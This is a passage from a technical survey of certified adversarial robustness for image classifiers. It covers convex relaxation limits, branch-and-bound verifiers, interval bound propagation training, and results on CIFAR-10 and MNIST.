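For the network trained on attacked images at radius 0.1, the triangle relaxation certified about 10 percentage points more images than the fast method, but still about 46 points fewer than withstood the attack. Part of this gap may come from successful changes that the attack missed. Most of it, at least 27 points, comes from robust images that the exact solver could certify but the triangle relaxation could not.

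Salman and colleagues also estimated the largest radius they could certify for ten images of digits and ten from CIFAR-10. On the digits, the attack caused a wrong label at 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary training or training on attacked images, and at less than 1.5 times for networks trained on linear bounds. On CIFAR-10, it did so at 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for all networks.

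They named three sources of the looseness. Each neuron's relaxation starts from separate bounds on the neurons' inputs, errors in early layers widen the bounds in later ones, and every unstable neuron adds some error. They also noted that a barrier to verifying existing networks may not limit training, since networks trained with interval bounds had reached the best certified accuracies of the time.

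Salman's team measured bounds on networks that were already trained, so their results do not show whether other networks with the same accuracy would have tighter bounds. Baader and colleagues' theorem covers every network that computes the maximum, but the errors it proves unavoidable could be too small to matter in practice.

### Verifiers that branch on neurons

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) got past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. It replaced the triangle, which depends only on the range of a neuron's total input, with constraints that involve the neuron's individual inputs. The fast algorithm built on these constraints certified more than the best possible triangle method.

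Branch and bound has since had more success. The verifier splits the problem into two cases according to whether an unstable neuron's input is negative. The neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a relaxation. A case is finished if its lower bound is positive. Otherwise, the verifier splits another neuron. Once it has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each remaining case, and the bounds are exact if the verifier computes them under that case's conditions. The universal barrier does not apply, because several convex sets together can describe a set that is not convex.

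Early verifiers of this kind used linear programming solvers to handle the conditions. CROWN is much faster but could not include them. Suppose a case covers inputs x and y in [-1, 1] with x ≥ y, and the function to minimise is 2x - y. Without the condition, the minimum is -3, at x = -1 and y = 1. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang and colleagues subtract β(x - y) from the function, for some β ≥ 0. This never raises the function where the condition holds, so the new function's minimum over the whole box is still a valid lower bound for the case. With β = 1 the function becomes x and the bound becomes -1, the true minimum for this case. Gradient ascent finds good values of β for all the split neurons at once, on the same graphics processors that run the network.

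This made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than with linear programming solvers. When stopped early, the method also certified more images than relaxations designed to get past the barrier, including semidefinite programming, which is usually the tightest relaxation and took about a thousand times as long. A verifier based on the method won the 2021 international competition for neural network verification.

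In the November 2026 version of their paper, Mao and colleagues still describe branch and bound as the most effective complete approach, meaning one that settles every specification given enough time. They also report that applying multi-neuron relaxations before branching improves results. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, as expected from the hardness results, so these verifiers work best on networks that have few unstable neurons after training.

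## What training with interval bounds does to a network

Training determines how many unstable neurons a network has. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all the leading methods of certified training rely on interval bounds, even though tighter relaxations certify more images on ordinarily trained networks. The impossibility and approximation theorems describe which networks exist, but the one gradient descent finds depends on how the interval loss changes with the weights.

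### How the interval loss shrinks the box

Suppose there are two classes and a training example has the label +1. If interval analysis gives the output an interval with centre c and radius ρ, the lower bound is c - ρ, and the usual loss for it is

log(1 + exp(-(c - ρ))).

Gradient descent can reduce this loss by raising c or by lowering ρ. The gradient is large while the lower bound is negative and becomes nearly zero once the bound is well above zero.

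In a network without activations, ρ is the input radius multiplied by each layer's matrix |W| in turn. Increasing the size of one weight by a small amount h increases ρ by the product of h, the radius of the weight's input neuron, and the factor by which later layers widen the result. None of these numbers is negative, so the radius term pulls every weight in every layer towards zero. The pull is strongest on weights whose input intervals are wide and whose outputs are widened most by later layers.

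This pull also acts where the ordinary loss has no gradient. In the earlier tent network with the extra terms K ReLU(x + 2) - K ReLU(x + 2), the ordinary loss doesn't depend on K, but the interval loss grows with K. If one weight K controls both terms, interval training shrinks it towards zero.

With ReLUs, training can also reduce the radius by switching neurons off. The bounds have a subgradient for all weights, which lets *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) add them to a training loss as a penalty.

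### Propagation tightness

A smaller box is not necessarily a more precise one. Halving the weights of the last layer halves the interval radius, but it halves the true radius too. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, therefore measure precision by the ratio

τ = (radius of the exact bounds) / (radius of the interval bounds),

which they call propagation tightness. A tightness of 1 means that the interval bounds are exact, and a tightness near 0 means that they are very loose.

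Exact bounds are hard to compute for ReLU networks, so Mao and colleagues estimate tightness locally. They hold fixed which neurons are on at a given input and compare how fast the exact output box and the interval-bound box grow as the input box expands from that point. This ignores neurons that switch on or off within the input box, which make up only about 1% of neurons in the networks and at the radii researchers usually study. On a small digit network trained at radius 0.05, the local value was within 0.5% of the true tightness for radii up to 0.05, and within 2.2% at radius 0.1.

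Those few neurons still matter for the three-point theorem. At every input except 0, the tent network 1 - ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) has only one active neuron, so its local tightness is 1. But its provable radius at 0 is half its robust radius, and all of that loss comes from the two kinks at 0. The second tent network, -1 + ReLU(x + 2) - 2 ReLU(x), has a local tightness of 1/3 wherever both neurons are active.

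### The signs that make interval bounds exact

Mao and colleagues show when interval bounds are exact for two linear layers with no activation between them. Let V be the weights of the first layer and W those of the second. Input j reaches output i along one path through each hidden neuron k, and that path has weight W_ik V_kj. The bounds are exact on every input box if and only if, for each pair of input and output, no two paths have weights of opposite sign.

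Suppose the two layers have to compute x + y and x - y. The hidden layer can compute 2x + y and x + 2y, and the output layer can then get x + y as a third of their sum and x - y as their difference. If both inputs have radius r, both outputs have a true radius of 2r. The hidden neurons each have radius 3r, so interval analysis gives the outputs radii of 2r and 6r. The tightness is 1 for the first output and 1/3 for the second, where x arrives along one path with weight 2 and along another with weight -1.

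No choice of non-zero weights makes both outputs exact. Four paths run through each hidden neuron, one for each pair of input and output. The product of the four path weights includes each of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights twice, so it is positive, and an even number of the paths have negative weights. But the required function has three positive coefficients and one negative. At least one path through each neuron must therefore have the wrong sign, and other paths have to cancel it.

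Zero weights avoid the problem. If the hidden layer just passes on x and y, the second layer can compute the sum and the difference with exact bounds. The theorem that Mao and colleagues prove for larger matrices requires all the relevant weights to be non-zero.

Under that assumption, only the signs in one row and one column of the overall matrix are free to vary in an exact network with d inputs and d outputs. For d = 10, that is 19 signs out of 100. Any two outputs must therefore respond in the same direction to every input, or in opposite directions to every input. A ReLU network is less constrained because different neurons are active in different regions, so the signs can change between regions. For example, the tent function rises in one region and falls in the next.

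### Tightness before training

Training starts from random weights, for which interval bounds are very loose. Suppose the weights of two linear layers are independent and normally distributed around zero, with m hidden neurons between the layers. Each input then reaches each output along m paths with random signs. The true output radius depends on the size of the paths' sum, which typically grows like √m, while interval bounds add up the sizes of the paths, giving a total that grows like m. Mao and colleagues compute the exact ratio of the expected true radius to the expected interval radius. For large m it is close to √(π/(2m)), or about 0.125 for 100 hidden neurons and 0.056 for 500. The ratio is about √2 times as large for two-layer ReLU networks, since on average half of the neurons are off.

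Depth makes the bounds much looser. For L linear layers with at least m neurons each, the tightness is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋, so six layers of width 500 start with a tightness below 0.0002. Scaling the initial weights can keep the boxes from growing with depth, but it doesn't change the tightness, because it scales the exact and interval bounds by the same factor.

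*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that interval bounds grow exponentially relative to the exact ones even when every layer preserves distances. In the plane, for example, rotating a square by 45 degrees makes its enclosing box √2 times as wide. Eight such rotations return every point to where it started, but the interval box is then 16 times as wide.

### What interval training changes

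Mao and colleagues prove that, in deep linear networks, the part of the gradient due to the box does not reduce tightness. The proof assumes that tightness is the same for every pair of input and output. It also assumes that, in relative terms, the interval radii are at least twice as sensitive to the weights as the exact radii. Neither assumption follows from the training method, so most of the evidence that training has this effect comes from experiments.

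A small convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. With interval training, the tightness of the bounds rose with the radius until it reached 0.98. Training on attacked images hardly changed the tightness. At radii up to 0.005, interval training gave lower certified accuracy than training on attacked images because it reduced standard accuracy so much. From radius 0.01 upwards, it gave higher certified accuracy.

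The next table compares methods on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10. SABR applies interval analysis to a small box around an attacked image instead of the full box. IBP-R trains on attacked images with a light interval penalty, and COLT uses no interval bounds. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

| Training | Radius | Tightness | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
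|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| Intervals | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| Attacked images | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| Intervals | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

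At both radii, standard accuracy falls as tightness increases. At 2/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy has a tightness of only 0.033, so a branching verifier does not need nearly exact interval bounds to certify many images. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy.

These methods differ in more than tightness, but SABR allows a cleaner comparison because one setting controls the size of its box. On a seven-layer network at 2/255, shrinking the box reduced tightness and raised both standard and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy stopped rising when the box reached 0.4 times the full radius, where tightness fell below one half. Mao and colleagues also found that tightness depends mainly on the size of the box propagated in training, and much less on the radius at which the network is meant to be robust.

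### Width and depth

Width makes interval bounds looser at the start of training, but a trained network needs width to keep them tight. Suppose the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a much larger input space. A linear layer with k neurons can encode each point without loss, and a second layer can reconstruct it. If the subspace is randomly oriented, interval analysis of these two layers widens a box by a factor of about 0.64k. With k = 100, the interval box is about 64 times as wide as the input box, while the exact bounds are only about 8 times as wide. A hidden layer as wide as the input can copy the input instead, which does not widen the box.

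Mao and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that interval analysis certified. The share rose up to seven layers and then fell. Tightness was lowest at seven layers and higher in deeper networks, a sign that training was restricting their weights more severely. Widening the seven-layer network, up to 16 times the standard width, kept raising the share, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

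On test images the gains from width were mostly small:

- A fourfold increase raised SABR's certified accuracy on digits at radius 0.3 from 93.38% to 93.85%.
- Doubling the width raised IBP-R's from 60.87% to 62.03% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.
- With plain interval training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, doubling the width lowered certified accuracy slightly, from 34.17% to 33.98%, although the text of the paper reports an improvement in every setting.

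The effect was much larger in a fully connected digit classifier with six hidden layers. Widening the layers from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy at radius 0.1 from 67.71% to 79.89% and lowered tightness from 0.871 to 0.803.

### The cost in standard accuracy

Interval training lowers standard accuracy even when carefully tuned. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same seven-layer network with many methods under shared settings. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave a standard accuracy of 91.27%, while interval training gave 67.49% at radius 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255. They also found that networks trained for certification have fewer active neurons, as one would expect if training narrows the bounds by switching neurons off.

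Most current methods let the user choose how much standard accuracy to give up. MTL-IBP, for example, trains on a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on attacked images. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched automatically for each method's best combinations of standard and certified accuracy. SABR was generally better where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified results. The trade-off depended on interactions between many settings, so no single weight determines it.

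### The paradox of certified training

Tighter relaxations have often trained worse networks than interval bounds have. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) calls this the paradox of certified training, because interval training restricts the network heavily, and a tighter relaxation should train a better network by needing fewer restrictions to prove the same thing.

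The table compares intervals with four tighter relaxations, each used for both training and certification. hBox uses intervals only for unstable neurons and keeps everything else exact. CROWN and DeepZ use linear bounds, and DeepZ's upper and lower lines are parallel. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden neurons and linear bounds for the output. The tightness score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, measured on one ordinarily trained digit network, and is different from τ. The last four columns give certified accuracy in percent for convolutional networks, at radius 0.3 for digits and clothing and 8/255 for the others.

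| Relaxation | Tightness score | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Digits | Clothing | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | – |

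Intervals did best in all of these comparisons. CROWN ran out of memory on CIFAR-10. The only network in the study on which intervals did worse was a fully connected clothing classifier, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and intervals 40.4%.

The bounds from hBox are at least as tight as interval bounds on every network, so hBox certifies any network at least as well as intervals do. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox would therefore do no worse than training with intervals. Its worse results must come from gradient descent finding worse weights.

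Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss, one of which is continuity. For an unstable neuron, CROWN uses a lower line with slope 0 if the neuron's interval lies mostly below zero and slope 1 if it lies mostly above. In the one-neuron network ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x in [-1, 1], this makes CROWN's lower bound 1 for w up to 0 and w for w above 0. If gradient descent minimises this bound starting from w = 0.5, it decreases w until w passes 0, where the bound jumps up to 1. The gradient there is 0, so w stays where it is. The interval lower bound is 1 for all w up to 1 and then rises without a jump.

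hBox has jumps for a different reason. For ReLU(x + w) - ReLU(x + w), its lower bound approaches -2 as w rises towards 1, and then jumps to 0 when the neurons become stable. Interval bounds stay at -2. Here the relaxation becomes exact so suddenly that the gradient gives no warning of the improvement.

The other property is sensitivity, measured by the degree of the polynomials that describe how the output bounds change with the weights. If we move the first-layer weights a distance t in a fixed direction, interval bounds on the output are piecewise linear in t. The upper line in CROWN and DeepZ has slope u/(u - l), where the neuron's bounds l and u also depend on t, so the output bounds become ratios of polynomials. Adding these ratios over many neurons and layers can produce very high degrees. For three affine layers of width 100 with ReLUs between them, Jovanović and colleagues' formulas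 give a degree as high as 60,000 for CROWN and DeepZ, 20,100 for CROWN-IBP, and 1 for intervals and hBox. The high figures are upper limits, but in plots of trained networks DeepZ's loss was also strongly curved early in training.

Part of the evidence for continuity is a controlled experiment in which Jovanović's team loosened the interval bounds before each ReLU by amounts that jumped as the bounds changed. They varied the number of jumps while keeping the average looseness about the same. At one level of looseness, certified accuracy on digits was 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with many. Loosening by a constant amount, which causes no jumps but is looser overall, gave 80.0%, so a few jumps were worth accepting for tighter bounds. There was no similar test of sensitivity alone, and the case for it rests largely on DeepZ, the one relaxation in the table that is continuous but sensitive.

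The team also tried to fix the relaxations. Removing CROWN's switch between lower lines, for example, created new jumps elsewhere or made the bounds much looser. None of the modified relaxations produced better networks than intervals did.

### Smoothing the loss

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) keep the relaxations unchanged but replace the loss at weights θ with its average over normally distributed random changes to θ. They prove that this average is continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided that the original loss doesn't grow too fast. They also argue that smoothing makes poor local minima shallower, though their proof covers only a single weight and ignores the loss outside the minimum's neighbourhood.

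In the one-neuron example, smoothing with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives the CROWN bound a slope of about -0.3 at w = 0. Gradient descent from the right now stops at about w = 0.26 instead of continuing past w = 0. The original bound is lowest just above 0, so smoothing shifts the minimum slightly. More smoothing would shift it further, so the amount of smoothing has to suit the problem.

Averaging the loss over all random changes to the weights takes too much computation, so Balauca's team tried two approximations. PGPE evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite random changes and estimates the slope from the differences. It needs no derivatives but is very slow. Training a network of about 5,000 weights took 304 GPU hours with 256 evaluations per step. RGS averages the ordinary gradient at two randomly changed sets of weights, which only doubles the computation needed for training.

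The table shows certified accuracy in percent for a three-layer network. A branching verifier did the certification, regardless of how the network was trained.

| Dataset and radius | Intervals, ordinary gradient | Linear bounds, ordinary gradient | Linear bounds, PGPE | Linear bounds, RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 38.95 | 41.14 |
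| Digits, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.28 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 22.19 | – |

With smoothing, linear bounds outperformed interval bounds at the small radii, including on larger networks. On a five-layer network with 1.25 million weights, linear bounds with RGS certified 59.34% of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP.

The theory does not fully explain why RGS works. Averaging gradients misses jumps in the loss, because the gradient on either side of a jump carries no information about it. In the one-neuron example, the average slope is positive for every w, so RGS would still move w across the jump. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS may not recover the gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps.

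Their results also show that the paradox does not always hold. On a smaller five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training with linear bounds reached 53.16% certified accuracy even without smoothing, while plain interval training reached only 45.36%. Which relaxation trains better therefore depends on the network and the radius.

Interval training still has an advantage at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the smaller five-layer network reached 29.12% with interval training and 25.25% with smoothed linear bounds. Starting the smoothed training from the interval-trained network gave 29.25%, still slightly below MTL-IBP's 29.62%. Balauca's team suspects that large boxes make many more neurons unstable, and that only the heavy restrictions of interval training keep verification feasible. Linear bounds were also too computationally demanding for the team to use on the standard seven-layer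 network. In the published version of *CTBENCH* in 2025, Mao and colleagues still described intervals as the most effective relaxation for training.

### When interval training provably succeeds

Interval training can provably reach zero error on its training data, but the known guarantee covers only very small radii. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) studies a ReLU network with one hidden layer of m neurons and no biases. The hidden weights start at random values, while the output weights are randomly set to 1/√m or -1/√m and never change. Training follows the gradient of the interval loss in infinitely small steps. The paper's convergence theorem also assumes that no input in one example's box is a multiple of an input in another example's box.

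If the radius is small enough and the network wide enough, with high probability the interval loss decreases exponentially until interval analysis confirms the label of every training example, though this result does not cover new examples.

The proof uses the fact that in a very wide network, each neuron's weights need to change only slightly. As long as they stay close to their initial values, the loss falls at a steady exponential rate. The time before they move too far grows like √m. In ordinary training, the bound on the initial loss does not grow with m, so a wide enough network always has enough time.

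With intervals, the bound on the initial loss contains a term proportional to the radius times √m, because the widths of the m neurons' intervals add up without cancelling. The same effect makes interval bounds so loose on wide, randomly initialised networks. Widening the network increases the time available for training and the time needed at the same rate, so it helps only if the radius is small.

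For n examples with d inputs, the last step of the proof requires a radius below a constant times

p²λ²/(d^2.5 n^4),

where p is the allowed probability of failure and λ measures how independently training can adjust the outputs for different examples. (The theorem as printed has n³ instead of n^4.) For 1,000 digit images, the denominator is about 1.7 × 10^19. The paper gives no value for the constant, but the guarantee is unlikely to reach the radii that people use in practice.

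The guarantee concerns a single radius, so it is compatible with the three-point theorem. It also doesn't apply directly to those points, because a network without biases gives all positive multiples of an input the same label and so could not classify points on a line with alternating labels.

To test the effect of width, Wang and colleagues trained networks to distinguish the digits 2 and 5 at a fixed radius. At radius 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons. At larger radii, the error got stuck near 50%, no better than guessing. The theorem does not cover the usual practice of increasing the radius slowly during training.

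## Training results since 2018 and whether the theorems explain them

Interval methods work on seven-layer image classifiers when the perturbation radius grows slowly during training, and researchers have improved them several times since 2018. The newer methods use interval bounds for only part of the training loss and a tighter verifier for the final proof. Certified accuracy is still far below the accuracy of ordinary networks, and in 2021 Mirman and colleagues presented their theorems as the explanation for this gap.

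### From full boxes to partial ones

Gowal and colleagues' method propagates the whole box around each training image, and it needed hundreds of passes over the data to increase the radius to its full size. CROWN-IBP, published by Huan Zhang and colleagues in 2020, starts with linear bounds on the output and moves to pure intervals as the radius grows. The linear bounds need a separate calculation for each class, so Xu and colleagues later bounded the final loss directly, which divides the work by the number of classes.

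In 2021 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened the training schedule. They chose starting weights for which the interval bounds grow at a constant rate from layer to layer, and added a penalty that controls which neurons are on or off. They also put batch normalisation before every ReLU, rescaling each neuron's values by their mean and spread over a batch of images. Later interval methods have adopted these changes.

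All these losses are upper bounds on the worst-case loss in the box. Three later methods gave up that guarantee in order to restrict the network less:

- SABR (Müller and colleagues, 2022) gives its small box near the attacked image a radius of λε, where ε is the full radius, and keeps it inside the full box. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it also shrinks the output box of every ReLU towards zero.
- TAPS (2023) cuts the network in two. It propagates intervals through the first part and runs an attack on the second part, so that an estimate that is too pessimistic partly cancels one that is too optimistic. STAPS does the same with SABR's small box.
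- MTL-IBP (De Palma and colleagues, 2024) weights the attack loss by 1 - α and the full interval loss by α.

The tent network 1 - ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) shows how the losses differ. For inputs within 0.9 of 0, its lowest output is 0.1, so the true worst-case loss for the label +1 is log(1 + exp(-0.1)), or about 0.64.

| Method | What the loss uses | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | lower bound on [-0.9, 0.9], which is -0.8 | 1.17 |
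| CROWN-IBP | linear lower bound on the output, which is 0.1 | 0.64 |
| SABR, λ = 0.1 | interval lower bound on [0.72, 0.9], which is 0.1 | 0.64 |
| TAPS, cut after the ReLUs | lowest output on the box of ReLU values, which is -0.8 | 1.17 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.01 | 99% attack loss, 1% interval loss | 0.65 |

SABR's bound is exact for any λ up to 1/2, because the small box then stays on one side of the kink at 0. TAPS gives no improvement here, because the box of ReLU values contains the pair (0.9, 0.9), which no input can produce, and the attack on the second part of the network finds it.

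If the attack misses the worst input, any of the three newer losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss. A low training loss therefore does not prove robustness, and a separate verifier has to check it after training. Researchers now use branching verifiers such as MN-BaB, which relaxes several neurons jointly, and α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds, and often allow them 1,000 seconds per image. But some interval training is still necessary. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues also trained networks only on attacked images, and for these networks MN-BaB could not certify any of the first ten test images within that time.

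### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

All results in the next table are for the same seven-layer convolutional network. With ordinary training, its standard accuracy is 91.27%. The last row comes from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, and the others come from Mao and colleagues, who retuned every method.

| Training | Verifier | Standard, 2/255 (%) | Certified, 2/255 (%) | Standard, 8/255 (%) | Certified, 8/255 (%) |
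|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | MN-BaB | 88.67 | about 0 | 78.71 | about 0 |
| Intervals | MN-BaB | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB | 67.60 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.59 |
| SABR | MN-BaB | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| TAPS | MN-BaB | 74.44 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.25 |
| STAPS | MN-BaB | 77.05 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | MN-BaB | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
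| Adversarial distillation | α,β-CROWN | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |

At 2/255, the methods that use intervals only partly certify 5 to 9 percentage points more images than full interval training and have 7 to 12 points higher standard accuracy. At 8/255, they gain up to 6 points of standard accuracy but almost no certified accuracy.

Retuning reduced the lead of the newer methods. In the original publications, which used different verifiers and training schedules, MTL-IBP certified 10.4 percentage points more images than interval training at 2/255 and 0.47 points more at 8/255. When Mao and colleagues compared the methods, the differences were 8.4 and 0.13 points. They also found errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. Some programs computed its statistics on fragments of a batch, and others used different statistics for the attack and the ordinary loss, so the two losses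 were computed on slightly different networks. Published settings also often overfitted, so the team increased a penalty on large weights until training and validation accuracy roughly matched.

Reporting one result per method doesn't show how the method trades standard accuracy against certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's full Pareto front, the settings for which no other setting tried was better on one measure without being worse on the other. For each search, they trained 100 networks, ranked them with fast incomplete verifiers, and checked the best ones with α,β-CROWN. CROWN-IBP gained almost 6 points of standard accuracy at 2/255 over its best published results, and SABR gained more than one point on both measures. Some of the older methods' improvement came from restoring a gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the interval loss, which later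 work had dropped.

At 8/255 the same search often failed to beat known certified accuracies, but it did find networks with similar certified accuracy and higher standard accuracy. Every method tested produced some of the best networks at this radius. Plain intervals and CROWN-IBP did best where standard accuracy was high, while SABR and MTL-IBP did best where certified accuracy was high. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled, with only marginal gains since interval training began.

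Researchers commonly tune these methods on the test images, which inflates the published figures. When Kaulen's team tuned on separate validation images instead, every front on CIFAR-10 was worse.

Adversarial distillation replaces the attack part of MTL-IBP's loss. It first trains a teacher network on attacked images. It then trains a student network to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones, with an interval loss to keep the student verifiable. Ordinary attack training always rewards larger score differences between the right class and the others, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the student's scores for them should differ by log 18, or about 2.9. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* suggests that having a finite target makes the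 loss smoother.

De Palma's method also distils from a robust teacher, but it matches the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. When both methods used the same teacher and settings, networks trained to match probabilities could be certified on 65.20% of the images at 2/255, compared with 59.80% for networks trained to match features. De Palma's own networks had reached more than 64%, so more tuning of feature matching might close much of the gap.

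The best certified accuracy at 2/255 was 60.5% in 2020 and has risen by less than five points in the six years since. At 8/255, interval training had already reached 34.97% certified accuracy in the 2021 paper by Shi and colleagues, less than one point below the latest ReLU result.

### Where the accuracy is lost

Mao and colleagues also report how many test images stayed correctly classified under attack. The table uses that figure to split the gap between the ordinary network's 91.27% accuracy and the certified accuracy into three parts, in percentage points.

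| | Intervals, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, 2/255 | Intervals, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of standard accuracy | 23.78 | 12.45 | 42.76 | 36.99 |
| Correct, but an attack succeeds | 11.39 | 11.13 | 13.03 | 18.26 |
| Withstands the attack, but not certified | 0.11 | 3.28 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Total gap | 35.28 | 26.86 | 55.99 | 55.86 |

A better verifier could recover only the third row. The theorems concern true statements that interval analysis fails to prove, but MN-BaB does not depend on interval proofs. If the limits of interval analysis cause the gap, they must do so by making training produce less accurate and less robust networks.

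Results from training without intervals suggest how large that effect could be. In the same study, the better of two methods that train only on attacked images produced networks that correctly classified 72.42% of test images under attack at 2/255 and 42.48% at 8/255. These networks are still 18.9 and 48.8 points below the ordinary network, which is 70% and 87% of MTL-IBP's total gap.

That leaves 8 points at 2/255 and 7 points at 8/255 as a rough measure of how much robust accuracy this architecture loses when it is trained to be certifiable. The true loss could be smaller, since a stronger attack might fool the uncertified networks on more images. Standard accuracy falls much more. At 8/255 the uncertified network classifies 78.95% of the clean images correctly, and MTL-IBP's network classifies 54.28%. Distillation shows the same pattern at that radius, where the student has almost 20 points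 less standard accuracy than its teacher but only 5.3 points less accuracy under attack.

### The case for the theorems

In the introduction to their preprint, Mirman and colleagues say that their result gives a strong negative answer on interval-provable networks, "thus explaining the provable training gap". They mean the gap between a certified accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10 and a standard accuracy above 95%. Later in the preprint, they write only that the result "helps to explain" this gap.

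Training results gave good reason to suspect that intervals were limiting progress. Researchers had published many improvements to certified training, most of them based on intervals, but the best results were barely improving. The theory available at the time did not explain this, since it showed that interval-certifiable networks could approximate any continuous function and that interval training could converge. A theorem on the limits of intervals that covered ReLU networks of every size would also explain why larger networks had not helped.

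Their argument can be extended to radii below the limit. In the family given earlier, networks that certify the three points at a radius close to 1 have steep sides, and a network with one hidden layer needs margins that grow exponentially along a row of flips. Training tends to avoid extreme weights, so a trained network might lose accuracy at radii that the three-point theorem does not exclude, because the networks that would do better have weights or sizes that training never reaches. No one has proved a bound of this kind for deep networks, but the results at 8/255 since 2021 fit the idea. Very different training methods have all reached certified accuracies near 35%, while SortNet, whose operations avoid the interval limit, reaches 40.39%.

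The 60% record does not fit the explanation, because it came from COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020), which trains without interval bounds. Interval bounds are also extremely loose on COLT's networks, so the network behind the 2021 comparison was neither trained nor certified with interval analysis. About 4 of the 35 points come from comparing different architectures, since the seven-layer network reaches only 91.27% even with ordinary training.

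In the abstract of the 2022 journal version, Mirman and colleagues still describe stagnating progress, but they no longer say that their theorem explains it. Mirman's two coauthors, Baader and Vechev, later wrote a paper with Müller and Mao on tighter relaxations. In it, they call the accuracy gap "wide and poorly understood" and treat it as an open question whether convex relaxations cause it.

### How far apart the classes are

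The three-point theorem excludes only classifiers that interval analysis can certify at every radius up to half the distance between neighbouring points. How close the usual test radii come to that limit depends on the distance between images with different labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this distance for several datasets as the largest difference in any pixel value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the two closest images with different labels are 0.212 apart. Test images are at least 0.220 from any training image with another label.

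Pixel values come in steps of 1/255, so 0.212 is 54 steps and the limit, half of that, is 27 steps. A radius of 8/255 is therefore 30% of the limit, and 2/255 is 7%. Zhang and colleagues list nearly the same limit, 0.106, in their follow-up paper on distance networks.

The next table compares this share with the accuracy gap, which is the standard accuracy of the ordinary network minus the certified accuracy of adversarial distillation. For TinyImageNet, the distance comes from *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020).

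| Dataset | Radius | Smallest distance between classes | Radius as a share of the limit | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.212 | 0.07 | 26.2 |
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.212 | 0.30 | 55.4 |
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 0.737 | 0.81 | 5.5 |

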